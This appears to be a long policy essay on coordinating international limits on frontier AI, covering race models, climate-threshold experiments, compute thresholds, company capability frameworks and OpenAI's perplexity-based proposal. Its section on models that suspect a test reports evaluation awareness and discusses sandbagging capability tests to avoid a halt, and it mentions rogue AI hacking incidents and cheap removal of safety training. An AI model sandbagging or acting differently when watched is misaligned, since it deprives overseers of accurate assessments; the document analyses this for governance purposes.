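The July incident crossed borders easily, starting on a British government agency's computers and reaching GitHub, an American platform where programmers share code. A state can still do a good deal to protect itself from attacks like this by securing its networks, checking outside code carefully and supervising the developers on its territory. These measures work well when a country can learn from an attack and repair the damage, but they are much less useful against irreversible harm, which a single failure in any country could cause.

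A national ban has the same weakness. Aguirre (2025) argues in *How to not build AGI* that developers can generally get around a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Aguirre would therefore leave most AI systems to national management and have states jointly prohibit the few developments that nobody should pursue, above all a runaway process leading to superintelligence.

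The premise is weaker for the United States and China, which host most of the frontier developers. Either could remove a large part of the current risk by restraining its own companies, and together they could remove most of it for now. Aguirre himself stresses that the most capable systems need huge amounts of specialised hardware, which is expensive and very hard to make, so a developer could not easily set up in a country without it. Almost all other states have no frontier developer to restrain and can only try to influence these two.

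### Why rivals go further than they want to

Researchers often explain the third premise with a race model, a simplified game in which caution slows a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first, and its level of care is the probability that its system is safe.

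Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, and that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The leading team can then take only as much care as its lead in skill, because with any more it would lose. If its lead is 0.1, its level of care is 0.1 out of 1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. Without a rival, it would take full care and run no risk.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams and extra hostility can both increase the danger, which also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Yet almost all of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far a company has automated its AI research. If the model is right, publishing how close the race is could make it more dangerous unless the competitors have also agreed on a limit.

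The interviews partly support the premise. A startup founder said that the leading companies "need to and want to win against each other", and that holding a model back is expensive. A former researcher at a frontier company feared that the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control of the field. But pressure to use such systems quickly for competitive advantage came up as a concern in only three of the 25 interviews. A professor from China said Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and interested mainly in making money. If so, American developers may be overestimating how hard their Chinese rivals are racing. That would not slow the race much, since developers respond to what they believe about their rivals.

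The pauses of 2026 count against a strong version of the premise. OpenAI halted valuable work for weeks, by its own account at "great cost", and it mentioned no promise by competitors to do the same. However, it was reacting to an accident in its own systems, and it planned to resume. A developer can stop for two weeks without losing its place in the race, but not indefinitely. Aguirre is referring to indefinite stops when he claims that the dynamics of the race make it very difficult for anyone to stop alone.

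### How a line helps rivals coordinate

Rivals who are each willing to stop if the others do must still agree on where to stop. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied a simple version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice had any advantage except that each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

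Adversaries can use focal points as limits. Schelling's example was poison gas. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it because the rule is simple, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

AI capability has no obvious equivalent of "no gas". It increases by degrees, and a limit at a particular test score is closer to "some gas", because negotiators could equally well have chosen a slightly higher score. A ban on AI that improves itself without human involvement sounds more like a natural stopping place, but developers already use AI for much of the work of improving it. This is an argument for naming a line in advance, because a public agreement can make a limit stand out when none does by itself.

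But a focal point helps only parties who already want to stop. Whether they want to stop depends on what they expect to happen if they continue. The best evidence on this comes from research on climate treaties.

### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models countries that can each cut emissions at their own expense. If their combined cuts fall short of a certain amount, all of them suffer a catastrophe. Barrett calls this amount a threshold, but "danger point" is clearer here because the amount is a fact of nature rather than a level that people choose.

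Suppose countries know exactly where the danger point is, and the catastrophe would be far worse than the cost of avoiding it. If the others are doing their part, no country gains by doing less, because its own shortfall would bring on the catastrophe. Everyone doing their part is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In a second, much worse equilibrium, everyone expects failure and nobody makes the effort. A treaty only has to steer countries towards the better equilibrium, because once they are there, in Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

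When the danger point could be anywhere within a wide range, a country that does slightly less than its share makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. That country gets the full benefit of doing less, while all countries share the added risk. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all cooperated but each does better by not cooperating. Barrett concludes that an uncertain catastrophe gives countries more reason to cooperate without making them more likely to do so.

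Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

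When the players knew the danger point, eight out of ten groups bought enough chips to avoid the catastrophe. Another ten groups knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. The most common purchase was 15 chips per player, an obvious focal point. Other groups knew only that the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. On average, they proposed a target of 166 and pledged about 158, but bought only 77. None of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty avoided the catastrophe, and half of them didn't know the size of the loss either.

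The collapse follows from each player's incentives. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. All ten players together gain €2, so the group benefits from a purchase that leaves the buyer €0.80 worse off.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how narrow the range of possible tipping points has to be for cooperation to hold. They calculated that cooperation should be stable only if the range is no wider than the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. They tested five ranges with 100 students each.

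| Where the danger point could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, about where the theory predicted. In the 145 to 155 condition, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the 140 to 160 condition, every group failed.

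A warning partway through could help, but it has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Nine out of ten groups contributed $120 when they knew that was the amount needed, but only three did when the danger point could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups started with the same wide range but got a warning halfway through. Four out of ten reached $120 when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and seven out of ten did when it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. With so few groups, even the larger improvement was not statistically significant.

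Negotiators on AI are in a similar position to the experimental groups that faced a wide range of possible danger points. Tests and incidents act as warnings, but the failures of July 2026 did not narrow down where loss of control would begin. The experiments also suggest that disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be is a smaller obstacle than disagreement about where the danger point lies. However, every player knew that a danger point existed, while some AI researchers doubt that there is one or that capability creates the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues note that people cooperate more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none, so persuading governments that one exists would be useful even if nobody could locate it.

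Results from students playing for a few euros may not carry over to governments, and AI differs from the game. Emission cuts add up, so one country can partly make up for another, but a single AI developer that passes the danger point could cause the catastrophe for everyone. This makes restraint easier when the danger point is certain, because nobody can pass it and leave the others to prevent the harm. It also means that one reckless or mistaken party could make restraint fail. The two groups that failed in 2012 despite knowing the danger point each failed because one member bought far less than promised.

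### A worked example with forty steps

Suppose a state is deciding whether to let its developers take the next step in capability. The step is worth 5 to the state, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If the state knows that the danger point lies at the next step, it expects 5 − 100 = −95 from advancing and 0 from holding back, so it holds back.

Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie at any of the next 40 steps. The next step carries a risk of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so the expected loss is 2.5. Advancing brings an expected net gain of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the state advances.

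The state will then face the same choice again. The risk of each further step rises slowly, because fewer possible locations remain. After ten safe steps, the next one carries a risk of 1 in 30 and an expected loss of 3.3, which is still less than the expected gain. The expected loss doesn't reach 5 until the 21st step. A state that follows this reasoning will take 20 steps, each beneficial on average, which together carry a 50% risk of catastrophe.

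Advancing is worthwhile as long as the danger point could be in more than 100 / 5 = 20 places. This threshold corresponds to the 15.8 chips in the experiment, and it depends on the stakes. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the state would hold back even if the danger point could be in as many as 199 places. A government that takes human extinction seriously might therefore stop even if it had little idea where the danger began. But a government that expects decisive military superiority from the next step will put the gain much higher than 5.

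Other states would suffer from the catastrophe too. If 20 states would each lose 100, the first step brings one member 5 but creates an expected loss of 50 for the group. The group therefore has reason to forbid a step that the member still has reason to take.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two states are rivals, the gain of 5 is a lead at the other's expense, and the risk depends only on the highest level either reaches. If both advance, neither gains a lead. The table shows a state's expected result, depending on what it and its rival do.

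| Where the danger point lies | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the next step | Hold back | 0 | −105 |
| At the next step | Advance | −95 | −100 |
| Anywhere in 40 steps | Hold back | 0 | −7.5 |
| Anywhere in 40 steps | Advance | 2.5 | −2.5 |

When the danger point is certain, a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. When it could be anywhere in the 40 steps, each state does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance and end up with −2.5 each, although both could have had 0.

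### Whether an agreed line can replace a known danger point

Suppose the two rivals agree not to take the next step. The agreement sets a stopping point for both, but crossing it still adds 2.5% to the risk. The numbers in the table therefore stay the same, and each state still has a reason to advance.

Climate negotiators tried a shared threshold in 2009, when the Copenhagen Accord recognised a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Countries' voluntary pledges fell so far short that they were virtually guaranteed to miss the target, Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, scientists had never settled on 2°C as the danger point, and within a year of the accord negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. Governments had agreed on a number without knowing where the danger point was, and each could assume that its own emissions would not push warming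 past it.

An agreement can, however, penalize states that cross the line. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Each country therefore wanted to join as long as it expected others to. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 2.5 gives a state reason to hold back if its rival does, and a penalty of more than 5 gives it reason to hold back regardless. If the other parties would detect only half of all violations, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. Whether a threshold deters states therefore depends on both verification and penalties. Some strategists propose that rivals sabotage an offender's project instead.

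The parties' expectations could also help hold the threshold. If both rivals believed that the first breach would end all restraint and start a ten-step race, crossing the line would carry a 25% risk, an expected loss of 25, for a gain of at most 5. The line would then deter them much as a known danger point would, because their own expectations would make it dangerous to cross.

Neither state would want to carry out this threat. After a breach, both would be better off agreeing on a new line one step further on than racing towards a catastrophe. A state that foresees this can cross the first line and expect to negotiate the next. The line could then move up one step at a time, and the rivals would run the same risks as before. Barrett similarly argues that treaty enforcement in general stays weak if countries can renegotiate after a violation, even when they deal with each other repeatedly.

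Scientists could provide a third source of restraint if they agreed that the danger began just past the line and governments believed them. The rivals would then be in the upper half of the table, where holding back is rational and the line needs little enforcement. The 2014 experiment suggests that scientists would have to estimate precisely where the danger begins, and no current test of AI is nearly precise enough.

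The fourth premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. An agreed line mainly helps rivals who have some other reason to stop.

### Why the argument calls for action now

Even a well-enforced line is useless once someone has passed the danger point. Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The experiments offer some support for this urgency. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of a tipping point tend to come late, when there may be little left to do. Parties would also give up less by agreeing before anyone reaches the line, when they only hope to have such a system, than afterwards, when the leader already owns one and perhaps relies on it.

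Acting early also has a downside. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. In the worked example, states that stop 30 steps short of the danger point forgo the gains from those 30 steps. Supporters can reply that states can relax a limit that proves too strict but cannot reverse a catastrophe. That is a good reason to set the limit cautiously, but a line that everyone expects to move is a weaker focal point.

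States can start developing verification and penalties before they agree on a threshold. Both take time to set up, and states would need them wherever they eventually set the threshold. A government that accepts the first three premises has as much reason to start this work now as to argue over the exact level.

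## Computing power and capability tests as measures

Countries that agreed to halt at some level of AI capability would each need a way to tell whether a model had reached it. A good measure would rise with the danger, let outsiders check a developer's figure, and keep its meaning as training methods improve. California already requires its technology department to consider similar criteria when it reviews each year whom the state's frontier AI law covers. The criteria listed in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* include whether developers can know before training that the rules will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it.

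### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attackers and report serious incidents.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used a figure ten times higher. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about the training, their protection of the model's weights, and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training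 run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

All three rules use compute only to decide which developers have to test and report. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of their top speed, perform roughly 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with access to the data centre could check the compute a developer reports against the number of chips, the electricity bill and the operating records.

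Without that access, outsiders have to guess, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, he writes that several of them probably used less than 10²⁶. His earlier estimate was therefore probably too high by a factor of at least three for those models, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

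### How better methods erode a fixed figure

Researchers improve training methods all the time, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. They describe this with effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the method:

effective compute = operations × efficiency

If efficiency triples every year, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations loosens quickly:

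| Years after the limit is set | Effective compute the limit allows | Operations needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 27× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A compute limit would have to fall by two thirds every year to represent the same effective compute. At this rate, the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order would provide about 30 times as much effective compute in December 2026 as when he signed it.

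Tripling is still a reasonable assumption. Nesov, an outsider, estimates that the training methods that became available in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. No single multiplier can be exact, however, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A regulator who measured progress on small runs would then underestimate how fast a limit on large runs was losing its effect.

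Better algorithms may now matter more than bigger training runs. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. California's count includes operations spent on reinforcement learning but weights them the same as pretraining operations, although the two may add very different amounts of capability.

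### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the best evidence so far that the 10²⁶ threshold no longer marks the frontier. He wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. According to backslashN, the figures cover all post-training, including reinforcement learning.

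Developers had expected single training runs to grow. In March 2025, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him its Sonnet 3.7 model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above the threshold in February 2025, and projected that the number of such models would grow at an accelerating rate.

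Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest Claude models but not those just behind them. It may soon fail to cover the strongest ones too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, is mainly about pretraining loss as a possible measure. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

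SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, and McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ figure. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The legislature had already acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

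Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would probably bring most frontier models back under the law, but if training efficiency triples every year, about two years of progress would undo the tenfold cut.

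Total spending on compute is rising fast. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of this money goes to serving customers, but Kaplan says developers also need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rule on a company's total research compute would therefore cover more of the compute that drives progress than a rule on single training runs, but it would be harder to tie to any one model.

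Toh and Jain suggest that compute should "set a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a very large training run is enough reason to put a model under strict rules, but a small one is not enough reason to exempt it. This seems right, because compute is an easy way to choose which models to examine first but does not reliably show that a model is safe.

### How companies define dangerous capabilities

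A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. Evaluators compare how often each group succeeds, and the difference is called uplift. If 10 out of 100 novices succeed alone and 25 out of 100 succeed with the model, the model has raised the success rate by a factor of 2.5, and somebody has to decide whether that is too much.

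Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each try to set capability thresholds in advance in a safety framework. Their 2025 frameworks had broadly similar biological thresholds. Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon, and OpenAI's "High" level applied to one that gave novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Google DeepMind's depended on the additional harm expected from attackers with low to medium resources, which is closer to what people fear but which testers cannot observe directly.

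The companies differed more on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "Critical" level, which Astra has reached, required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind based its level on the additional harm from high-impact attacks. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would keep monitoring cyber capabilities but set no formal threshold for them.

Crossing a capability level usually triggers safeguards. At OpenAI's "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and at the "Critical" level it also needs them during development. Anthropic's levels trigger stronger protection of model weights and barriers to misuse. Google DeepMind's levels trigger tighter security and a review of the argument that the model is safe to deploy.

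AI research is the most revealing capability to compare because it bears directly on recursive self-improvement. The table gives each company's highest level for this capability in 2025.

| Company | Level | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research agent, or a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
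| Anthropic | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 average rate within one year | Security able to protect the weights from state-level thieves |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Tighter security for the weights and a safety review |

A model that doubled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns labour instead of speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since progress also depends on other kinds of work and on compute for experiments. A model might therefore replace a whole research team without doubling the pace of progress.

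The measures of speed also respond late. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a fivefold speed-up to four weeks per generation. If the company waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained, it could build about three more generations in that time. This is presumably why OpenAI also included the superhuman research agent, which it could detect earlier. The company would still have to decide what counts as superhuman.

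Each company could defend its own definition, but an international threshold would need a single one. Otherwise developers with equally capable models could reach different conclusions about whether they had to stop.

### Why tests can understate ability

A model that passes a well-designed test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too. It might have succeeded with better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time, or it might have refused a task it was able to do. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Testers who want to know what a stolen or downloadable model could do therefore have to test a version without refusals.

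AI systems have also improved faster than the tests used to measure them. According to an Anthropic text reprinted by 53AI, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark that asks them to reproduce research results, and had nearly solved it fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time they take a skilled person. It estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tests could measure. A 40-hour threshold would have been useless at that point, because METR could not have told whether the model had crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

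Combining many benchmarks into one score helps with this problem but leaves wide margins of error. Epoch AI's index scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. If states had set a threshold at 153, Gemini would have been over it and GPT-5.2 under it, but both ranges include 153, so either result could have been wrong.

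A deeper problem with the scores, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI capability exists on which one point always means the same improvement. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. A treaty could still use such a score to rank models, but negotiators could not assume that a limit ten points above today's best model would permit the same increase in danger as the last ten points did.

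#### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Awareness of being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model may act better when it detects that it is being watched. Anthropic ran automated alignment audits on four of its recent models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports that the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so Kaplan treats the result as preliminary.

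Capability tests are less at risk from a model's suspicion that it is being tested, since suspicion alone does not make the model less able. It would have to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that knew a high score would trigger a halt might have a reason to sandbag, and its developer might have a reason to make it do so. One check is to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it does not in only four of every hundred, which is too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

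### Checking a company's verdict

The company that built a model holds most of the evidence on whether it has crossed a threshold. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's assessment relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Members of the public who read METR's opinion therefore cannot repeat its work.

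In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its third safety level, but thought the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding independent evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. This would do much to solve the problem of access, as long as both companies keep their promises. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state government recommendation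 that goes further and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

Few governments could evaluate AI capabilities themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, covered 24 countries. Most had institutions for governing AI but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study nevertheless recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It defines frontier AI by capability and rejects a definition based on any fixed amount of training compute.

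### Writing a capability into law

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Including precursors makes sense, because a ban on superintelligence alone could not take effect until somebody had built it. But the precursor traits must be ones that existing models lack, unless the aim is to ban those models too. *Reason*, an American libertarian magazine, criticized the bill in November under a headline that begins *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

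Any list of traits is open to this objection. If legislators name a skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or doing original research, they will probably describe a model already on sale. If they add a degree, such as "superhuman", they need a test to show where it begins, and the companies' own definitions show how much that choice matters. The objection is serious for legislators who want to stop only the next dangerous step, but it matters less to people who want to halt development now. The bill would also pause advanced AI development.

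Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Taken literally, that wording would let a developer avoid the cap by having one employee approve the design. A workable law would have to specify how much people must contribute, and the main evidence of their contribution would be the developer's own records.

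The AI Act avoids some of these difficulties because exceeding its threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. This lets the law account for more efficient training, but it replaces a number anyone can read with an official's judgment. The standards for that judgment are still unsettled. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to model their risks with "state of the art" methods, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. Within the EU, a developer can challenge the Commission's decision in court, but the United States and China have no common authority whose judgment both would accept.

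## The proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on AI's general ability that their own company, OpenAI, would have to obey. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested measuring progress towards such a limit by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with figures showing that models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in ability.

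### The two principles

The first principle is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold.

The second principle resembles the companies' own safety frameworks, except that every company would face the same thresholds. The first goes further, because a developer could have to stop even with excellent evidence that its model was well behaved. Altman and Brockman justify this principle by arguing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

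Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. They also give no timetable.

OpenAI's leaders used to be more specific about enforcement. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit any project above a capability threshold. They wanted to exempt much weaker systems so as not to "water down the focus" on the most powerful ones, according to The Decoder.

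Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the 2026 essay a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer who couldn't demonstrate safeguards. His criticism is fairer when applied to letting the limits rise with human abilities, because if a person working with an AI assistant counts as a more capable person, every better assistant raises the limit on AI.

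### Loss and perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The average is the pretraining loss:

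loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is about 0.95 and the perplexity is e^0.95, or about 2.6. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.6 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

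In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models for the first time. The losses cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The perplexities and probabilities below follow from those figures.

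| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

These differences are small for such a large change in ability. Much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict, and even a weak model gets it right. The remaining improvement has to come from harder tokens, which a model can predict well only by inferring what the program is supposed to do.

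Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mainly harness it. Perplexity would therefore track general ability regardless of how much of the research AI did. Reasoning at length before answering does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity does not capture any gains from it.

Pachocki doesn't know what the next capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current ways of monitoring models, especially reading their written reasoning, to get worse as the loss falls. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage proposing "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's reasoning monitors. Pachocki gives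 neither a figure for that limit nor a starting date, according to *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Choosing the figure would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph. Groundbreaking mathematics turned out to arrive at about 0.76, but this doesn't show what will arrive at 0.70. Negotiators would be choosing a limit without knowing where the danger point is. Cooperation collapsed under that condition in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

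### How quickly developers would reach each limit

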